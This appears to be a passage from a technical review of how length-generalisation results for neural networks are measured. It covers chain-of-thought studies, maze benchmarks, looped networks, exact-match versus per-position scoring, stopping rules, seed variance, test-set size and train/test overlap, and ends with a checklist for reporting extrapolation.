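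### Chains of thought outside the training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled the training data completely by training models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. The models learned to apply two operations to strings of two to six letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The chain of thought shows the string after each operation. Applying the two operations in turn to APPLE gives NCCYR and then CCYRN.

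The study varies the combination of operations, the length of the strings, the number of steps and the format of the question. It reports that chains of thought work on data close to the training data but become unreliable after even moderate changes. When the test reversed the order of the two operations used in training, models got 100% of the answers right but 0% of the chains. The order doesn't affect the result, so a model could follow the steps in the order it had learned and still reach the correct answer.

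In another test, models had seen each operation in some combinations, but never the second operation applied twice. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly every time but gave the right answer in only 0.01% of cases. They improved rapidly with a tiny amount of data from the new combination (about 0.015%).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and isn't logical inference. They support this with a theorem, which says that the average error on new data is at most

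training error + 2BΔ + a small term for limited data

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how far the new data differ from the training data, from 0 to 1. When every test problem is longer than any in training, the two sets don't overlap, so Δ is 1. The theorem then only bounds the error at about 2B, which is always true. It can't predict failure on longer problems, and it is consistent with cases where transformers trained from scratch have extrapolated well, such as addition with suitable position signals. The experiments are better evidence, but they concern models trained on data with very little variety, far less than a commercial language model's training data has.

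### Mazes for models that make images

The same uncertainty affects models that produce pictures. In AMAZE, a benchmark from 2026, these models draw the path through a maze or complete a Queens board, at increasing sizes. *Think Before You Paint* (Skierś, Grzanka and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for several ready-made models. GPT-image-1 solved 5.4% of mazes on the first attempt and no Queens boards, while NanoBanana-Pro solved 4.8% of mazes and 30.4% of Queens boards.

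Such low scores are weak evidence of what a model could learn. Bagel, an open model with 14 billion parameters, solved no mazes before it was trained on the task and 87.2% afterwards. A network by Skierś and colleagues, with about 10 million parameters, solved 85.3%. It combines an image generator with a looped network that works on the puzzle before each drawing step.

The looped design's advantage over an ordinary image generator trained on the same data grew with puzzle size. On hexagonal mazes, the ordinary generator fell below 50% after size 11, while the looped design stayed above 50% up to the largest size. On circular mazes, both declined sharply. Only the results for sizes absent from the training data would count as length generalisation.

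## How scoring and selection change the reported accuracy

Two research groups can test the same network on the same larger problems and report very different accuracies. The score depends on how they count errors, which sizes they test, when they stop a looped network and which training runs they include. Some of these choices make a network seem to extrapolate when it doesn't, and others hide real extrapolation.

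### How small errors add up

Exact-match accuracy falls with length even if a network's accuracy per symbol stays the same, because longer answers have more places for an error. If each output symbol is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all n symbols are right with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.999, this is 96.8% at 32 bits and 59.9% at 512.

A drop in accuracy on longer inputs therefore does not necessarily mean that the procedure is failing. One check is to convert each exact-match score into an error rate per symbol, −ln(accuracy) / n, and see whether it stays constant as the length n increases. With recall and progressive loss, the prefix-sum networks of Bansal and colleagues solved 99.96% of 48-bit strings and 97.12% of 512-bit strings. These scores correspond to about one error in 120,000 bits and one in 17,500. At a constant error rate, accuracy on 512-bit strings would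 have been 99.6%, so the networks became somewhat less reliable on longer strings.

Errors in a running sum are often not independent. Suppose a network updates its sum bit by bit and slips on 0.1% of updates. Each slip flips every later answer until another slip flips them back. The table compares, on 512-bit strings, this network with one that makes isolated errors at the same rate.

| Score | Isolated errors | Slips that carry forward |
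|---|---|---|
| All bits right | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Average over all bits | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Last bit only | 99.9% | 67.9% |

The two networks score the same on exact match, but their accuracy on the last bit differs by 32 points. Reporting both exact match and per-position accuracy gives some idea of what kind of errors a network makes.

Exact match can also be too strict. Bansal and colleagues report that their network solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 cells. Of the other 26 answers, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. If wrong pixels were scattered at random and 74 answers were perfect, about 22 would have one wrong pixel and four would have more. The actual split of 20 and six is close to this, so the errors look like rare, isolated mistakes rather than a failure to find the path.

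Each maze cell is a block of 2 by 2 pixels, so taking the majority colour in each block would correct any single wrong pixel in that block. Scoring the same answers by cell would make them right on at least 94 of the 100 mazes.

### Chance levels and mostly black images

Per-pixel accuracy, by contrast, is too lenient, since even an all-black answer to a maze scores highly. The table compares that answer with two others for a 9 by 9 maze whose route covers 11 of the 49 open cells.

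| Answer | Pixels right | Route pixels marked | Marked pixels on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 92.4% | 0% | None marked |
| Every open cell white | 73.6% | 100% | 22.4% |
| First six cells of the route | 96.5% | 54.5% | 100% |

A solver that stops halfway scores 96.5% on per-pixel accuracy, and one that marks nothing scores only four points less. This metric therefore overstates the performance of any solver that marks few cells. The last two columns are more informative, but only when read together, because a solver can find the whole route by marking every open cell. All three of these solvers score 0% by exact match.

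When the score of a trivial answer is known, a simple rescaling makes results easier to compare:

(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

The baseline is the score from blind guessing or from the best trivial answer. With the all-black image as the baseline, the half-finished route scores 54.5%. On a task with five equally likely answers, a raw score of 33% is only 16% of the way from chance (20%) to perfect.

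### Why one larger size doesn't predict the next

A score at one larger size can mislead readers about the score at the next. For example, when Bansal and colleagues trained networks with the loss that gives later iterations more weight, the networks solved 93.8% of 33 by 33 mazes but none of the 59 by 59 mazes.

Something in the computation must have broken down between the two sizes, because compounding errors can't explain the drop in accuracy. The larger images have about three times as many pixels, so a constant error rate per pixel would have left an accuracy of about 83%. A paper that tested only up to 33 by 33 would have reported successful extrapolation. The same training loss did less harm on prefix sums, where networks trained with it still solved 72.5% of 512-bit strings.

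An average over several sizes depends on which sizes the researchers include. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* reports the average accuracy over nine lengths from 20 to 60, and the longest length at which mean accuracy is at least 90%. On binary addition, its best method averaged 45.0%, and the longest such length was 30 digits. If the test had stopped at 30 digits, the same networks would probably have averaged above 90%.

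Average accuracy and the greatest length at which accuracy stays above 90% can rank methods differently. On Unique Set, a task in which the network lists the distinct symbols of a sequence in order of first appearance, one training method averaged 78.5% and another 73.2%. But the first stayed above 90% only up to length 35, and the second up to length 40. Reporting the full curve of accuracy against input size avoids having to choose between the two measures.

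### Choosing when to stop

A looped network produces an answer after every iteration, so researchers need a rule for which answer to score. Suppose a network gives the right answer to one maze only from iteration 10 to 20, and to another only from iteration 30 to 40. It scores 100% if researchers pick the best iteration for each maze, but at most 50% if they use the same iteration for both, and 0% if that iteration is 25.

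Picking the best iteration for each problem requires the correct answers, so nobody could use this rule in practice. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* uses it to test whether a network reaches the right answer at any iteration, and separately reports accuracy under a usable stopping rule. The study compares four ways of setting the number of training iterations: a fixed 20, the input length, the input length plus or minus a random amount up to five, and a number drawn from a distribution the network learns. The table gives average accuracy at lengths 20 to 60 on Copy, a task in which the network must reproduce its input, over 18 runs per method.

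| Iterations in training | Best iteration for each problem | Usable stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% |
| Input length | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| Input length ± 5 | 55.9% | 54.4% |
| Learned | 43.2% | 41.3% |

The top method in the first column ranks second in the second column, where the third-placed method ranks first. On Unique Set, the accuracy of the networks trained with 20 iterations dropped from 66.1% to 24.4%. Part of this gap comes from the rule, which stops these networks after 20 iterations even on inputs of 60 symbols. The two methods that varied the number of iterations at random had much smaller gaps on all four tasks. Their answers changed less from one iteration to the next, so the stopping point mattered less.

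Scoring the best iteration is especially misleading when there are few possible answers. A network that guessed a parity bit at random in each of ten iterations would be right at least once on 99.9% of strings. Copy and addition don't have this problem, because a random guess at a whole output sequence is almost never right.

Evaluators can use a network's own confidence, instead of the correct answers, to choose which iteration to score. Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the output from the most confident iteration, after finding that confidence was a good guide to correctness on all three tasks of the 2021 suite. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* tests two versions of this rule. One chooses a single iteration for all test problems of the same length, using their combined confidence, and the other chooses separately for each problem. They did almost equally well on tasks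 where the network's answer settled, such as addition and copying, but choosing separately did worse on tasks where the answer kept changing. The combined version needs a batch of problems of equal length, which a user with one problem doesn't have. The paper's main results instead use a step count given in advance.

In their main comparison, Bansal and colleagues scored each kind of network at its best single iteration for each test set. This rule favours networks that reach a correct answer and then lose it in later iterations. The researchers also applied the most-confident rule only to the plain looped networks, which had neither recall nor progressive loss, and this gave those networks a further advantage. Networks with recall kept their accuracy over many iterations, so neither choice could help them much. The stopping rule therefore does not explain their lead, which would probably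 have been larger with a fixed number of iterations.

### Which training runs count

Researchers often leave failed training runs out of their results. Schwarzschild and colleagues found training on prefix sums unstable, so they kept only models that ended training with 100% accuracy on the training data. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 99%. For prefix sums, this removed six of the 20 networks trained with progressive loss but without recall, and none from the other groups.

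Such a filter uses no information about larger problems, so it doesn't select for runs that happen to extrapolate. But it can raise the average considerably. In the 59 by 59 maze test, the networks with both remedies averaged 97.3% after the researchers dropped one in five of the maze networks with recall. If the dropped networks had solved none of the mazes, the average over all runs would have been about 78%. The actual average must lie between these two figures unless the dropped networks were better than the rest.

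Choosing models by their scores on the larger problems is more serious, because the test then no longer measures performance on unseen sizes. Labovich defined his best models as those with the highest accuracy on the hard test set after 500 iterations. He notes that this selects the models that overthink least, and that many other runs did overthink. His scores therefore show what an architecture can achieve with well-chosen settings rather than what a typical run achieves.

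Milder forms of this are common. Bansal and colleagues selected checkpoints properly, saving the version of each network that did best on a held-out 20% of the training data. But they chose 400 filters per layer and 30 training iterations for prefix sums because these settings were enough to solve 512-bit strings, which they also used to test the network. Accuracy hardly changed with more filters or iterations, so the choice probably didn't inflate the result much.

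### Seven seeds reported in full

In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) report every run and never choose a checkpoint using sequences longer than those in training. Their networks combine a recurrent memory with attention over a few recent positions, and the task is to keep a running sum modulo five. Training sequences contain 1 to 40 numbers, with the correct remainder given at every position. The score is the share of sequences for which the network gets the final remainder right, so chance is 20%.

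The main results use the network after 40,000 training updates. As a check, the researchers also test the version of each network with the lowest error on 2,000 validation sequences of length 40. The table shows the basic network's percentage accuracy for all seven seeds.

| Seed | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 | Length 80, version chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 98.9 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 86.8 |
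| 43 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 23.6 | 87.0 |
| 44 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 19.5 | 57.7 |
| 45 | 99.0 | 86.3 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| 46 | 98.1 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| 47 | 98.4 | 86.6 | 33.0 | 89.9 |
| 48 | 98.4 | 65.2 | 26.4 | 77.8 |

At length 80, mean accuracy is 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Seeds 47 and 48 had identical scores at length 40 but were 21 points apart at length 80, so accuracy at the training length isn't enough to pick out the good runs. The same was true of transformers trained on addition. Accuracy at length 80 doesn't reliably predict accuracy at length 160 either, since seed 43 was among the best at 80 and close to chance at 160.

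Goo and colleagues wanted to reduce this spread. A recurrent network writes a change to its memory at each step. They let the top layer adjust each change slightly, using attention over the changes proposed at the previous 40 positions. For comparison, they trained a network whose top layer attends to ordinary internal states over the same distance. Which network looks best at length 80 depends on what one reports.

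| Network | Best seed | Mean | Worst seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 86.6% | 69.2% | 33.1% | 22.4 points |
| Attention to memory changes | 80.1% | 70.8% | 61.5% | 8.3 points |
| Attention to states | 82.7% | 74.8% | 68.2% | 6.2 points |

The basic network ranks first by its best seed but last by its mean or worst seed. Its rank also depends on the choice of checkpoint. With checkpoints chosen by validation, its mean rises to 74.9%, ahead of the 71.8% for the network that attends to memory changes.

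The researchers did use results on longer sequences to choose one setting, the limit on how large the adjustments to memory could be. They chose its value partly because it gave a small spread at length 80 in the first three seeds, which are among the seven. The four later seeds are a cleaner test, and in these the standard deviation is still lower for the network that attends to memory changes (9.9 points) than for the basic network (25.2 points).

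Accuracy can be poor even when it varies little between seeds. When the bottom layer, rather than the top one, attended to states, three seeds averaged 19.4% at length 80, no better than guessing, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

### How many test problems are enough

A perfect score on a small sample leaves room for errors. If a network fails on a share e of all problems, it gets n random problems right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on e of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. A network that solves 100 random mazes out of 100 could still fail on about 3% of all such mazes. If it solves 10,000 out of 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%.

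The same reasoning applies to failures. If a language model solves none of 25 puzzles of a given size, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Scores between 0% and 100% are more uncertain. For the 201 by 201 mazes, 74 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 65% to 82%.

With small samples, the highest score among several networks also tends to overstate that network's accuracy. Suppose ten networks all have a true accuracy of 80%, and researchers test each on its own 100 random problems. The highest of the ten scores will be about 86% on average, by luck. Testing the chosen network again on new problems removes this bias.

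Goo and colleagues tested on 1,024 sequences per length, which makes the accuracy of a single network uncertain by about three percentage points. Accuracy varied far more between networks trained with different seeds. With only seven seeds, the basic network's true mean accuracy at length 80 could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 90%. Extra training runs would narrow this range much more than extra test sequences, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

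In tests of ready-made language models, the seed usually controls the random choice of words in the answer, not the training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on mathematics questions, with 20 seeds each. Two of the tests had only 30 and 40 questions, so one question changed the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers also changed its score by up to 8 points.

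Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests. Averaging reduces the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. For a model that gets 30% of 30 questions right, the choice of questions can contribute a standard error of up to 8 points.

### Overlap between training and test problems

Duplicates between the training and test sets can inflate the baseline score at the training size. If researchers separately drew 10,000 different strings for training and 10,000 for testing, the sets would share about 1,500 strings at 16 bits but almost certainly none at 32. A network that memorised the 1,500 and solved 80% of the others would score 83%. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by splitting a single set of distinct strings. In the maze set, duplicates can add at most about one percentage point.

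Generating new problems throughout training doesn't prevent repeats among short ones. Goo and colleagues trained each network on about 64,000 sequences of each length from 1 to 40. Only 3,125 different sequences of five numbers from 0 to 4 are possible, so the network saw each about 20 times. Repeats are practically impossible among sequences of 40 numbers.

A larger problem can contain a smaller one. In a prefix-sum problem, each answer bit depends only on the input up to that point, so the first 32 answer bits of a 40-bit string are the complete solution to a 32-bit problem. A network trained on 32-bit strings that solved this part and guessed the rest would score 90% per position without any ability to extrapolate, though its exact-match accuracy would be 0.4%. On 512-bit strings, the same network would score 53% per position. If only the positions beyond the training length were scored,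 it would get 50%, which is chance.

### What a report of extrapolation should state

- The largest training size, every test size, and anything else that changes with size, such as the density of a graph.
- The accuracy at each size by exact match and per position, with the score of guessing or a trivial answer.
- The number of iterations at each size, and whether the stopping rule used the correct answers.
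- The data that guided the choice of settings and checkpoints, and the largest problem in it.
- The number of training runs, the score of each one, and how many the researchers left out and why.
- The number of test problems at each size, and the resulting margin of error.
- Any duplicates between training and test problems, and any part of the larger problems that a network could solve as a smaller one.
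- For language models, the number of answers per problem, the sampling settings and the limit on output length.
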